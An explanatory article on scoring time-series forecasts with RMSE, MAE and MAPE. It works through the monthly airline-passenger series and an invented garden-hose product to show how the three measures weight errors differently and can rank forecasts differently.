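# Comparing time-series forecasts with RMSE, MAE and MAPE: what each error measure emphasises and how to choose

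## What is being compared when two forecasting methods are scored?

Time-series forecasting is the estimation of a quantity's future values from its past ones, sometimes with the help of other information such as prices or public holidays. Retailers use it to decide how much to order, and power companies to decide how much to generate. The methods range from one-line rules to neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, and it is rarely possible to tell from theory which will do best on a given set of data. Forecasters therefore hold back the last part of the record, have each method forecast it, and measure how far the forecasts were from the actual values. They usually summarise the errors as one number per method. The three most common measures are the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and they may rank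 the same forecasts differently.

### The series, the forecast and the test period

A monthly time series is a list of values in order, one per month, such as a dairy's ice-cream sales. These sales may rise slowly from year to year, which forecasters call a trend, and they will almost certainly peak every summer, which makes the series seasonal. The remaining variation is irregular and comes from events such as a wet June or a broken freezer. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition, and that in practice each is usually a smoothed version of the series.

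A point forecast is a single number for a future month, such as 120,000 litres for next July. July's sales are uncertain, and the predictive distribution describes their possible values and the probability of each. The point forecast summarises that distribution, typically by its mean or its median (the value that sales are as likely to exceed as to fall short of). RMSE, MAE and MAPE score only the point forecast.

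Suppose the dairy has records from January 2019 to December 2025 and keeps 2025 as the test period. The forecast origin is then December 2024, the last month whose data a method may use. The horizon is the number of months between the origin and the month being forecast, so January 2025 has a horizon of 1 and December 2025 a horizon of 12. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives a rule of thumb that the test period should be about a fifth of the data and at least as long as the longest horizon of interest. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) held back the last 18 months of each of 1,045 monthly series. The series were 81 to 126 months long, so the test period took up between 14% and 22% of each.

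Which method scores best can depend on the forecast horizon. In the 2018 study, ARIMA, a family of models that predict each value from recent values and recent errors, was the most accurate method over the first six months, with an average error of 8.93% against 8.96% for a rival statistical method called Theta. Over the last six months, Theta was more accurate, with an error of 13.19% against 13.84% for ARIMA. These percentages are sMAPE, a variant of MAPE that divides each error by the average of the forecast and actual values. A dairy that plans production one month ahead and one that signs yearly supply contracts could sensibly choose different methods from the same results. Results from a single forecast origin also depend a good deal on luck, so careful comparisons repeat the test from several origins.

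### Why the fit to past data is a poor guide

Forecasting methods are compared on data held back from fitting because their errors on the fitting data, called residuals, differ from forecast errors in two ways. The method's parameters were chosen to make the residuals small, and residuals measure errors only one step ahead, while a forecast may have to reach twelve or eighteen steps. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, complained that statistical theory had concentrated on residuals even though applied work depends on forecast errors.

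A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any past perfectly by reproducing the noise along with the pattern. Noise, such as the effect of a wet June or a broken freezer, will not recur in the same places. Forecasters call this overfitting. The 2018 study recorded fitting error and forecast error for 18 methods, and six of them show how much the two can differ. Fitting error here is the average squared residual as a percentage of the squared average level of the series, and forecast error is sMAPE one month ahead. The two columns use different formulas, so values can be compared only within a column.

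| Method | Fitting error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network (a small neural network) | 1.66% | 9.57% |
| Regression tree | 1.74% | 10.28% |
| Generalised regression neural network | 1.80% | 9.49% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.30% | 7.12% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.59% | 7.19% |
| Last value, adjusted for the season | 3.66% | 8.58% |

The three methods with the closest fit all forecast worse than the crude rule in the bottom row, which had the worst fit of all 18. A method can also both fit and forecast badly, as a nearest-neighbour method in the same study did, with errors of 3.30% on the fitted data and 11.49% on the forecasts. Sometimes the two errors are close. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* forecasts the Dow Jones share index one day ahead by adding the average past daily change to the latest value. The RMSE was 22.5 on the fitted data and 22.7 on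 genuine forecasts. This method estimates only one number, so it has little room to overfit.

Test data can also leak into training through time-series foundation models, large networks that a developer trains once on an enormous collection of series and that users apply to their own data without fitting. Even if users withhold the test period from their own procedure, the developer may have trained on it. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 such models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train any of them. In documented cases, overlap between training and test data improved test scores by over 50%. They also describe a subtler leak, in which a model trained on the German share index through the 2020 crash has indirect information about the American index over the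 same weeks.

One remedy is to test on months later than the training data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, did this with Google's TimesFM-3, whose documented training data end in 2023. They gave it and the competing methods 101 monthly economic series up to December 2024 and scored the forecasts for January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast, but the tests found no significant difference between it and any other competitor, including the other classical methods.

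### The seasonal naive forecast

The seasonal naive forecast for next July is simply last July's value. With $T$ for the origin, $h$ for the horizon and $\hat y_{T+h|T}$ for the forecast made at $T$ of the value $y_{T+h}$, a monthly series gives

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = y_{T+h-12} \qquad (h \le 12),$$

and for longer horizons the last observed year repeats. It is the standard simple benchmark for seasonal series because the other obvious candidates fail on them for a known reason. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, explains that the plain naive forecast, which carries the latest value forward, always lags behind the season, while the average of all past values is too low in the high season and too high in the low one. On quarterly Australian beer production for 2008 to 2010, the example in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, the seasonal naive forecast had an RMSE of 14.3 megalitres.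 The historical average had 38.5 and the plain naive forecast 62.7.

An error of 8% means little until it is compared with the error of a simple method, and many elaborate forecasts do worse than a simple one. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on a contest to forecast Walmart's daily sales four weeks ahead. Of 5,507 teams, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 7.5% beat the best of the organisers' benchmarks. Some teams chose poorly among their own submissions. If every team had entered its best set of forecasts, 48.8% would have beaten the seasonal naive forecast. In *SynForecast* (2026), a study of artificial training data for forecasting models, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest error in two of ten comparisons. Both used hourly data, and in them a neural network used without further training had 2.4 to 5.4 times the error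 of the seasonal naive forecast.

The seasonal naive forecast is usually a weak benchmark on monthly data because it copies last year's noise and ignores growth. Suppose July sales equal a fixed July level plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecaster who knew the July level would have an RMSE of $\sigma$. The seasonal naive forecast's error is the difference between this July's noise and last July's, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about 41% larger. If sales also grow by a steady $g$ litres a year, each forecast for the coming year is too low by $g$ on average. Consistent with this, Ebrahim and his co-authors found that the seasonal naive forecast came last on 1,000 monthly series with an 18-month test period, with an sMAPE of 10.39% against 8.50% for automatic ARIMA and 7.82% for the best method.

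Beating the seasonal naive forecast is therefore a minimum requirement, and it is easy for a monthly series with a clear trend. The forecast is useful because it is the same for everybody. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, measures each model's skill as the proportion by which its error is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. If a model crashes on a task, the benchmark uses the seasonal naive score instead. MASE, a rescaled version of MAE, also takes its unit from this forecast.

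### Forecast errors, bias and accuracy

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast:

$$e_{T+h} = y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h|T}.$$

Forecast error is usually defined as actual minus forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) use this convention in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, as does most of statistics. The textbook chapter *Error measures* instead uses forecast minus demand, because people expect a positive error to mean the forecast was too high. An earlier chapter of the same book uses the statisticians' version, which makes another topic easier to explain. Slides from a February 2026 forecasting workshop in Kigali, *Forecast Quality* (2026), define error as actual minus forecast but bias as *minus* the average error. The choice of sign doesn't affect RMSE, MAE or MAPE, which discard it, but readers need to know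 it to interpret a reported "bias of +300 litres".

From here on, bias means the average of the errors with their signs kept. It does not measure accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Error measures* gives an example in which actual sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is 11 every month. Its errors alternate between −1 and +1, so its bias is zero even though it misses by 1 every month. A second forecast alternates between 9.5 and 11.5. Its error is +0.5 every month, so its bias is +0.5, but it misses by half as much as the first. Which forecast is better depends on the decision it serves. The first gets total sales over the ten months exactly right, which may be all that a buyer of storable goods needs. The second follows the monthly swings, but its total is 5 units too low.

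The two ideas meet in the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the errors}.$$

The MSE, which is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, is 0 + 1 = 1 for the flat forecast and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 for the alternating one. Bias therefore adds to the MSE, but the MSE alone doesn't show how much of it comes from bias. To monitor bias, forecasters often use a tracking signal, the running sum of the errors divided by their average absolute size, and treat it as a warning when the signal stays outside ±4. The alternating forecast's signal passes that limit in the fifth month and reaches 10 by the tenth.

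### The three formulas

To measure accuracy, one has to remove the signs before averaging. MAE does it by taking absolute values, RMSE by squaring and then taking the square root of the average, and MAPE by dividing each absolute error by the actual value of its own month. For a test period of $H$ months,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |e_{T+h}|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{T+h}^2}, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left|\frac{e_{T+h}}{y_{T+h}}\right|.$$

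The smallest useful example has two months. Sales were 100 litres and then 50; the forecasts were 98 and 56.

| | Actual | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 98 | +2 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Month 2 | 50 | 56 | −6 | 6 | 36 | 12% |
| Average | | | −2 | 4 | 20 | 7% |

The MAE is 4 litres, the MAPE is 7%, and the MSE is 20, which gives an RMSE of 4.47 litres. The bias is −2 litres, so the forecasts were too high on average. The squared bias contributes 4 to the MSE and the variance of the errors contributes 16.

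The MSE is in squared litres, which mean nothing to a dairy, so we take its square root to get the RMSE. RMSE and MAE are both in the units of the data. If the dairy recorded its sales in millilitres, the same forecasts would have an RMSE of 4,472 and an MAE of 4,000, while the MAPE would still be 7%. The choice of unit doesn't affect which method scores better on a single series, because both methods' errors are in the same unit. It does matter when averaging errors across series measured in different units, such as ice cream and electricity. Much of MAPE's popularity comes from the fact that percentages have no units.

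## How do the three measures score forecasts of a monthly seasonal series?

RMSE, MAE and MAPE agree almost perfectly on forecasts of a real seasonal series of airline passenger numbers, but they give three different winners for an invented product with a strong summer peak.

### Airline passengers, 1949 to 1960

The airline series gives the number of international airline passengers, in thousands, for each of the 144 months from January 1949 to December 1960. It is Series G in a textbook by Box and Jenkins, according to R Documentation's *Monthly Airline Passenger Numbers 1949-1960*. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) notes that forecasters still use it widely as a benchmark. All the scores below use the monthly values that mldata (2005) published. Traffic rose from 112 thousand in January 1949 to 417 thousand in January 1960,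 and the seasonal gap between the year's busiest and quietest months grew with it, from 44 thousand passengers in 1949 to 232 thousand in 1960.

Take December 1959 as the forecast origin and the twelve months of 1960 as the test period. Three simple forecasts differ only in how they treat growth:

- The seasonal naive forecast repeats the same month of 1959.
- The fixed-growth forecast adds 47.3 thousand to the same month of 1959. The average month had 381.0 thousand passengers in 1958 and 428.3 thousand in 1959, and 47.3 is the difference.
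- The percentage-growth forecast multiplies the same month of 1959 by 1.124, which is 428.3 divided by 381.0.

For January 1960 the three forecasts are 360, 407.3 and 404.7. The actual figure was 417, so the errors are +57, +9.7 and +12.3. The errors for the other months are calculated the same way.

| Month | 1959 | 1960 | Error, seasonal naive | Error, fixed growth | Error, percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
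| January | 360 | 417 | +57 | +9.7 | +12.3 |
| February | 342 | 391 | +49 | +1.7 | +6.5 |
| March | 406 | 419 | +13 | −34.3 | −37.4 |
| April | 396 | 461 | +65 | +17.7 | +15.8 |
| May | 420 | 472 | +52 | +4.7 | −0.2 |
| June | 472 | 535 | +63 | +15.7 | +4.4 |
| July | 548 | 622 | +74 | +26.7 | +5.9 |
| August | 559 | 606 | +47 | −0.3 | −22.4 |
| September | 463 | 508 | +45 | −2.3 | −12.5 |
| October | 407 | 461 | +54 | +6.7 | +3.4 |
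| November | 362 | 390 | +28 | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| December | 405 | 432 | +27 | −20.3 | −23.3 |

The twelve squared errors of the fixed-growth forecast sum to 3,403, for an MSE of 283.6 and an RMSE of 16.84 thousand passengers. The full set of scores is:

| Forecast | RMSE (thousands) | MAE (thousands) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 50.7 | 47.8 | 10.0% |
| Fixed growth | 16.84 | 13.28 | 2.88% |
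| Percentage growth | 16.84 | 13.43 | 2.95% |

The seasonal naive forecast does much worse on every measure because it ignores growth. All twelve of its errors are positive, so its bias equals its MAE, 47.8 thousand. The squared bias makes up 2,288 of its MSE of 2,571, or 89%, and the other 283 is the variance of the errors. The fixed-growth forecast adds 47.3 thousand to every seasonal naive forecast, which shifts all the errors equally and leaves their variance unchanged, so its whole gain comes from removing bias.

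The size of that gain depends a little on the measure. The fixed-growth forecast has an MAE 3.6 times smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's, a MAPE 3.5 times smaller and an RMSE 3.0 times smaller. The RMSE falls least because the remaining errors are uneven in size, and squaring gives the large ones extra weight.

The two growth forecasts score almost the same on all three measures. Their RMSEs differ by about 0.00016 thousand passengers, a sixth of one passenger. The fixed-growth forecast has the lower MAE by 0.15 thousand and the lower MAPE by 0.07 percentage points. Month by month, however, the forecasts are quite different. The percentage-growth forecast adds 42 thousand passengers in February and 69 thousand in August, while the fixed-growth forecast adds 47.3 thousand in both. Traffic actually rose by 74 thousand in July, when percentage growth was much closer, and by only 47 thousand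 in August, when fixed growth was almost exactly right. Each forecast was closer in six of the twelve months.

The two forecasts have nearly the same RMSE but make different kinds of error, which the RMSEs alone do not show. The errors of the percentage-growth forecast are less scattered, with a variance of 255 against 283 for the fixed-growth forecast. This fits the growing seasonal swing, which suggests that summer months should gain more passengers than winter ones. But traffic grew by 11.2% in 1960, after 12.4% in 1959, so the percentage-growth forecast was too high by 5.4 thousand on average. The squared bias adds 29 to its MSE, which makes the two MSEs nearly equal. The fixed-growth forecast has a bias of only +0.5 thousand, because the average monthly gain was 47.8 thousand in 1960 and 47.3 thousand in 1959.

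### How much one month can count

The fixed-growth forecast has its largest error in March 1960, when it misses by 34.3 thousand. That month's share of the total error depends on the measure. If all twelve months contributed equally, each would account for 8.3% of the total.

| Month | Share of squared error | Share of absolute error | Share of percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 35% | 22% | 24% |
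| July | 21% | 17% | 12% |
| December | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| November | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| The other eight months | 21% | 37% | 36% |

March alone accounts for over a third of the squared error in the RMSE. Its share of the percentage error is slightly larger than its share of the absolute error because MAPE divides each error by that month's traffic, and March 1960, with 419 thousand passengers, was quieter than the average month. July was the busiest month of the year, so its miss of 26.7 thousand is the second largest in thousands but only the fourth largest as a percentage, behind March, November and December.

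When the scores are this close, a single month can also decide which method wins. Without March, the percentage-growth forecast has the lower RMSE (13.49 against 14.22) and MAE (11.25 against 11.36), while the fixed-growth forecast still has a slightly lower MAPE (2.40% against 2.41%). Leaving out March helps the percentage-growth forecast more because its error that month was larger. One test year is too little data to say which growth rule is better.

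March is also the seasonal naive forecast's best month, with an error of only 13 thousand. The forecast assumes no growth, and traffic in March 1960 happened to be only slightly higher than in March 1959.

### Why March went wrong

The date of Easter is a likely cause. It fell on 29 March in 1959 and on 17 April in 1960, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's list. A forecast based on March 1959 therefore includes holiday traffic that March 1960 did not have, and the April forecast lacks holiday traffic that April 1960 did have. The economist Dean Baker similarly writes of news reports on air travel that when Easter moves from March to April, the year-on-year comparison will look bad for March and good for April. The effect on airports can be large for a few days. *Easter Air Traffic*, a 1962 New Zealand newspaper item on Papers Past, reports that the airline at Christchurch planned 71 aircraft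 movements for the Thursday before Easter, compared with its average of 40.

As expected, the fixed-growth forecast was too high in March, by 34.3 thousand passengers, and too low in April, by 17.7 thousand. Over the two months together it was still 16.7 thousand too high. The timing of Easter can't explain that excess unless it also changed how many people flew, because moving passengers between the months leaves their total the same.

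Easter seems to explain only part of the March miss. *Irregular holidays*, a chapter of an online book on seasonal adjustment, fits a model to all 144 months of this series and finds that the month containing Easter has about 1.8% more passengers, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. For a forecast of 453 thousand, that is about 8 thousand passengers, less than a quarter of the miss.

The mix of weekdays and weekends explains a little more. In the same book, *Trading days* finds that fewer people flew in months with more weekdays. March 1960 had 23 weekdays and 8 weekend days, compared with 22 and 9 a year earlier. Under the book's model, this difference lowers traffic by about 1%, or 4 to 5 thousand passengers. April 1960 had one fewer weekday and one more weekend day than April 1959, which raises traffic by about as much. Easter and the weekdays together account for roughly 12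 of the 34 thousand in March and 13 of the 18 thousand in April.

Two further facts count against Easter as the cause of the rest of the March miss. March 1959 was 44 thousand higher than March 1958, when Easter fell on 6 April, and that is slightly less than the average gain for the year. A large Easter effect should have made the gain stand out. The book's automatic procedure for finding months that don't fit the pattern also flags only May 1951. Most of the miss looks like ordinary irregular variation, which a forecaster working in December 1959 could not have foreseen. A method that took account of Easter dates could have removed the calendar part, because those dates were known in advance.

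### Elaborate models on the same twelve months

The two growth rules can be worked out by hand, yet their RMSE is slightly lower than that of the standard ARIMA model for this series, often called the airline model. Faraway and Chatfield (1998) used the airline model as their benchmark in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*. They used the same split, fitting models to the first eleven years and forecasting 1960 from December 1959. The airline model's squared errors sum to 3,910, which gives an RMSE of 18.05 thousand, compared with 16.84 thousand for each growth rule.

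Their neural networks varied widely in accuracy. A network that predicted each month from the previous four had an RMSE of about 221 thousand, more than four times that of the seasonal naive forecast. A network with 61 adjustable weights, using the previous thirteen months, fitted the past more closely than any other model compared, but its RMSE on 1960 was about 59 thousand, still worse than repeating last year's values. The most successful networks used only the months that matter for a yearly pattern, such as those one, twelve and thirteen months before the month being forecast. One of these, with six weights, had an RMSE of about 16.6 thousand.

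That lead over the airline model disappeared when Faraway and Chatfield held back the last 18 months instead of 12. The six-weight network's RMSE rose to about 38 thousand, while the airline model's stayed near 18 thousand. The growth rules' narrow lead over the airline model in 1960 may also depend on the choice of test period.

### An invented product with three winners

The airline series causes little trouble for any of the three measures, because its busiest month in 1960 had only 1.6 times the traffic of its quietest and the growth forecasts had no single very large error. For a product with a stronger season, each measure can rank a different forecast best. Suppose a shop sells garden hoses, with sales from January to December of 20, 20, 40, 80, 120, 180, 200, 180, 120, 80, 40 and 20, or 1,100 in the year. July sales are ten times January sales.

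Three forecasts for that year have different errors. Forecast A is 10 too low every month, which might happen if the forecaster forgot a customer with a standing order for 10 hoses. Forecast B is 4 too low in eleven months and 60 too low in July, perhaps because of a heatwave. Forecast C is 10% too low every month, which could happen if the forecaster got the seasonal pattern right but the general level too low.

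| Months | Sales per month | Miss, A | Miss, B | Miss, C | Miss in %, A | Miss in %, B | Miss in %, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, February, December | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| March, November | 40 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| April, October | 80 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12.5% | 5% | 10% |
| May, September | 120 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 10% |
| June, August | 180 | 10 | 4 | 18 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 10% |
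| July | 200 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 5% | 30% | 10% |

Each forecast comes first on one measure:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 every month) | **10.0** | 10.0 | 21.5% |
| B (60 in July, 4 otherwise) | 17.7 | **8.67** | 10.9% |
| C (10% every month) | 11.2 | 9.17 | **10.0%** |

A has the lowest RMSE because it has no large miss. It is off by 10 every month, so its squared errors sum to 12 × 10² = 1,200. B's July miss alone adds 3,600, three times A's total for the whole year, and its other eleven months add only 176. C's squared errors sum to 1,508. C is closer than A in the seven months from October to April, which lowers its sum by 528 relative to A's, but further out in the five months from May to September, which raises it by 836. June, July and August account for 70% of C's total.

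B has the lowest MAE because MAE counts every missed hose equally, so B's large miss in July is outweighed by its accuracy in the other eleven months. B is 6 hoses closer than A in each of those eleven months, 66 in total, and 50 hoses further out in July. Its total miss for the year is 104 hoses, against 120 for A. The margin over C is smaller, with 104 hoses against 110. B is closer than C by a total of 52 hoses across April, May, June, August, September and October, but further out by 40 in July and by 2 in each of January, February and December.

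C has the lowest MAPE because its misses shrink in step with sales. A's miss of 10 hoses is 5% of July's sales but half of January's. January, February and December account for 60 of the 1,100 hoses sold but 58% of A's total percentage error. B does better than A in those months, missing by 20% in each, and is closer than C in every month from April to October except July. But B's July miss adds 30 percentage points and the three quiet months add 60, so its percentage errors sum to 131 over the year, compared with 120 for C.

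The three-way split doesn't depend on choosing exactly 60 for B's July miss. Keeping everything else the same and changing only that number gives the following winners:

| B's miss in July | Lowest RMSE | Lowest MAE | Lowest MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or less | B | B | B |
| 33 to 37 | A | B | B |
| 38 to 65 | A | B | C |
| 67 or more | A | C | C |

A and B tie on RMSE when the July miss is 32 hoses, and B and C tie on MAE when it is 66. Between those two values B leads on MAE but not on RMSE, so the forecaster's choice between absolute and squared errors decides whether B is the best method.

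The same kind of split appears in published comparisons. *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting* (de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems for forecasting sunspot numbers. The first is a single conventional model. The second is a pair of conventional models, in which one forecasts the other's errors to correct them. The third is a hybrid pair, in which a conventional model corrects a model built from quantum-computing operations.

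| System | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conventional model | 0.0105 | 0.0885 | 110.8% |
| Conventional pair | **0.0044** | **0.0650** | 62.0% |
| Hybrid pair | 0.0109 | 0.0768 | **59.0%** |

The conventional pair had well under half the MSE of the hybrid pair and a lower MAE, but the hybrid pair had the lowest MAPE. De Carvalho and colleagues attribute the hybrid pair's MAPE result to its better forecasts of the lowest values, and they judge that the conventional pair followed the series better overall. The single model had a slightly lower MSE than the hybrid pair, but the hybrid pair's MAE was 13% lower, which they attribute to MAE being less sensitive to large errors. The hybrid pair's MAPE was 47% lower than the single model's.

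The seasonal naive forecast can also benefit from such a change of measure. On one family of simulated series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that it had the lowest MAPE of six methods, at 2.36%, followed by TimesFM-3 at 2.80%. When they scored the forecasts by MASE, the rescaled MAE, automatic ARIMA came first for every series length from 48 observations upward.

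## What do RMSE and MAE each emphasise?

RMSE and MAE use the same list of errors, but RMSE gives large errors more weight. RMSE squares each error, so an error of 20 adds 400 to the sum, as much as four errors of 10. MAE takes absolute values, so an error of 20 adds only as much as two errors of 10. Taking the square root of the mean squared error to get RMSE does not change how the forecasts rank.

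Squaring also means that reducing a large error lowers RMSE more than reducing a small error by the same amount. Forecast B for the garden hoses was 60 too low in July and 4 too low in every other month. Cutting the July error from 60 to 59 lowers the sum of squares by 119, while cutting another month's error from 4 to 3 lowers it by 7. Either change lowers the sum of absolute errors by 1. A forecaster therefore has reason to work on July first if the aim is to lower RMSE, but not if it is to lower MAE.

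Changing one month's value can reverse a ranking of forecasts. *Error measures* returns to its example of sales that alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months, and changes one actual value from 10 to 20 while keeping the forecasts the same.

| Forecast | MAE before | MAE after | MSE before | MSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (always 11) | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 9 |
| Alternating (9.5 and 11.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 11.25 |

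Before the change, the alternating forecast's MSE was a quarter of the flat forecast's. After the change, its MSE is higher, because it missed the unusual month by 10.5 and the flat forecast missed it by 9. Its MAE is still lower, because it was closer in the other nine months.

### How far apart the two numbers can be

RMSE is never smaller than MAE and never larger than MAE times the square root of the number of errors, $n$. The lower bound follows from a standard fact about variance, which is that the variance of any list of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For the absolute errors, the average of the squares is the MSE and the average is the MAE, so

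$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the absolute errors}.$$

*Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (Brassington, 2017) uses this identity to explain why RMSE is more sensitive to outliers than MAE. A variance can't be negative, so RMSE is at least as large as MAE. The two are equal only when every error has the same size, whatever its sign.

For the upper bound, square the sum of the absolute errors. The result contains every squared error plus the products of all pairs of different errors:

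$$\Big(\sum_i |e_i|\Big)^2 = \sum_i e_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}|e_i||e_j| \;\ge\; \sum_i e_i^2.$$

The left side is $n^2\,\text{MAE}^2$ and the sum on the right is $n\,\text{MSE}$. Dividing by $n$ and taking square roots gives $\text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n}\,\text{MAE}$. Equality requires all the products to be zero, which happens when at most one month has a nonzero error.

If a monthly forecast's absolute errors add up to 120 litres over a year, its MAE is 10 litres regardless of how the errors are spread across the months, but its RMSE depends on that spread.

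| Months with an error | Size of each error | MAE | RMSE | RMSE ÷ MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 120 | 10 | 34.6 | 3.46 |

RMSE can therefore rise while MAE falls. Moving from garden-hose forecast A to forecast B, for example, lowers the MAE from 10.0 to 8.67 but raises the RMSE from 10.0 to 17.7.

### The ratio of RMSE to MAE

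The ratio depends only on how the total error is spread over the months, so it gives a quick check on the shape of the errors. For errors that follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$, and the ratio is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25. If errors of every size up to some limit are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.15. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the normal and more very large errors, it is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

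In the airline example, the ratio of RMSE to MAE is 1.27 for the fixed-growth forecast and 1.25 for the percentage-growth forecast, about what normal errors would give. It is only 1.06 for the seasonal naive forecast, whose errors range from 13 to 74 thousand passengers but are all positive and mostly close to their average of 48 thousand. Brassington points out that as the bias grows, both MAE and RMSE approach the size of the bias, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Subtracting the average from each error first gives a ratio of 1.28, so the low ratio comes from the bias and not from unusually regular errors.

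A ratio near 1 can therefore mean either that errors of similar size fall on both sides of zero or that the forecast is consistently too high or too low. The signs of the errors distinguish the two cases. The statistician Robert Geary proposed the inverse of this ratio as a test of normality in 1935, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Geary, Robert Charles*. His test avoids the ambiguity by subtracting the average first, as in the formula that Gavrilov and Pusev implement in *geary.norm.test*.

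Twelve errors are too few to firmly establish the shape of their distribution. If a forecaster's errors were independent and normal, the ratio of RMSE to MAE over a twelve-month test period would usually fall between 1.1 and 1.4. A value of 1.27 is compatible with normal errors, but also with flatter or more sharply peaked distributions. A ratio above 2, like forecast B's 2.05, is a good reason to look at the errors month by month.

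### Bias and variance within the MSE

The rule that the MSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors follows from a short calculation. Write $b$ for the bias and split each error into the bias and whatever remains, $e_i = b + (e_i - b)$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{2b}{n}\sum_i (e_i - b) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - b)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the errors.

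By this split, bias made up 89% of the seasonal naive forecast's MSE for 1960. That bias is the growth in average monthly traffic from 1959 to 1960. In the mldata series, average monthly traffic grew by 13 to 48 thousand passengers every year from 1950 to 1960, so a forecaster could have expected the seasonal naive forecast to be too low.

It was harder to predict how far too low the seasonal naive forecast would be. Average monthly traffic grew by 40.2 thousand in 1957 but by only 12.6 thousand in 1958. A forecast made at the end of 1957 that assumed another 40.2 thousand of growth would have been too high by 27.6 thousand on average. Its RMSE for 1958 would have been 29.9 thousand, against 17.0 thousand for the seasonal naive forecast, although the variance of the errors was 131 for both. The correction for growth cut the RMSE by two thirds in 1960, but it would have raised the RMSE by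 three quarters in 1958.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, measured how much of the MSE came from bias in forecasts of the American economy that business economists made between 1953 and 1963. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged 287.6 billion dollars a year when actual spending averaged 296.4 billion, and bias made up 76% of their MSE. Bias made up less than 2% of the MSE in the same group's forecasts of industrial production. Adding a constant would therefore have greatly reduced the MSE of the spending forecasts but hardly changed that of the production forecasts.

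They also split the variance in two by fitting a straight line to the actual values plotted against the forecasts. A slope of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall by the right amount. A slope above 1 means the actual values swing more widely than the forecasts, a common fault when a series has seasonal peaks that grow from year to year. For the seasonal naive forecast of 1960, the slope is 1.09. Its departure from 1 accounts for 1.3% of the MSE, and the remaining scatter for 9.7%. Once the bias is removed, the slope's share of the remaining error is 12%.

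In *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) take this approach further by dividing the MSE into components such as season and variability. They argue that the MSE alone gives little insight into what a model does well or badly. They tested this division on three models of river flow at 1,021 gauges across the United States.

### Which is the better summary?

The debate over squared and absolute errors is more than two centuries old. Its recent phase began with Willmott and Matsuura's *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)* (2005), which argued that scientists should base comparisons of average error on MAE because RMSE combines the average size of the errors with how much their sizes vary and the square root of their number. In 2017, Willmott and Matsuura repeated the argument with Scott Robeson in the magazine *Eos*, adding that readers of the RMSEs in reports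 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change probably underestimate how accurate climate models are.

The identity linking RMSE and MAE proves that RMSE is not the average size of the errors, and someone who reads it that way will usually think a forecast worse than it is. Forecast B has an RMSE of 17.7 hoses but missed by 4 in eleven months out of twelve. Its MAE of 8.67 is the average miss, though not a typical one either.

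Their point about the number of errors is weaker. That number sets the upper limit on RMSE, but a larger number doesn't by itself raise RMSE. If a second test year repeated the errors of the first exactly, both measures would stay the same. However, as the Eos article notes, a longer period is more likely to contain outliers, which raise RMSE more than MAE.

The Eos article also claims that comparing models by their RMSEs "lacks merit", but this doesn't follow, because a comparison need not be about average error. Mincer and Zarnowitz knew that MSE gives large errors more than proportionate weight, and they didn't think this particularly inappropriate in economic forecasting.

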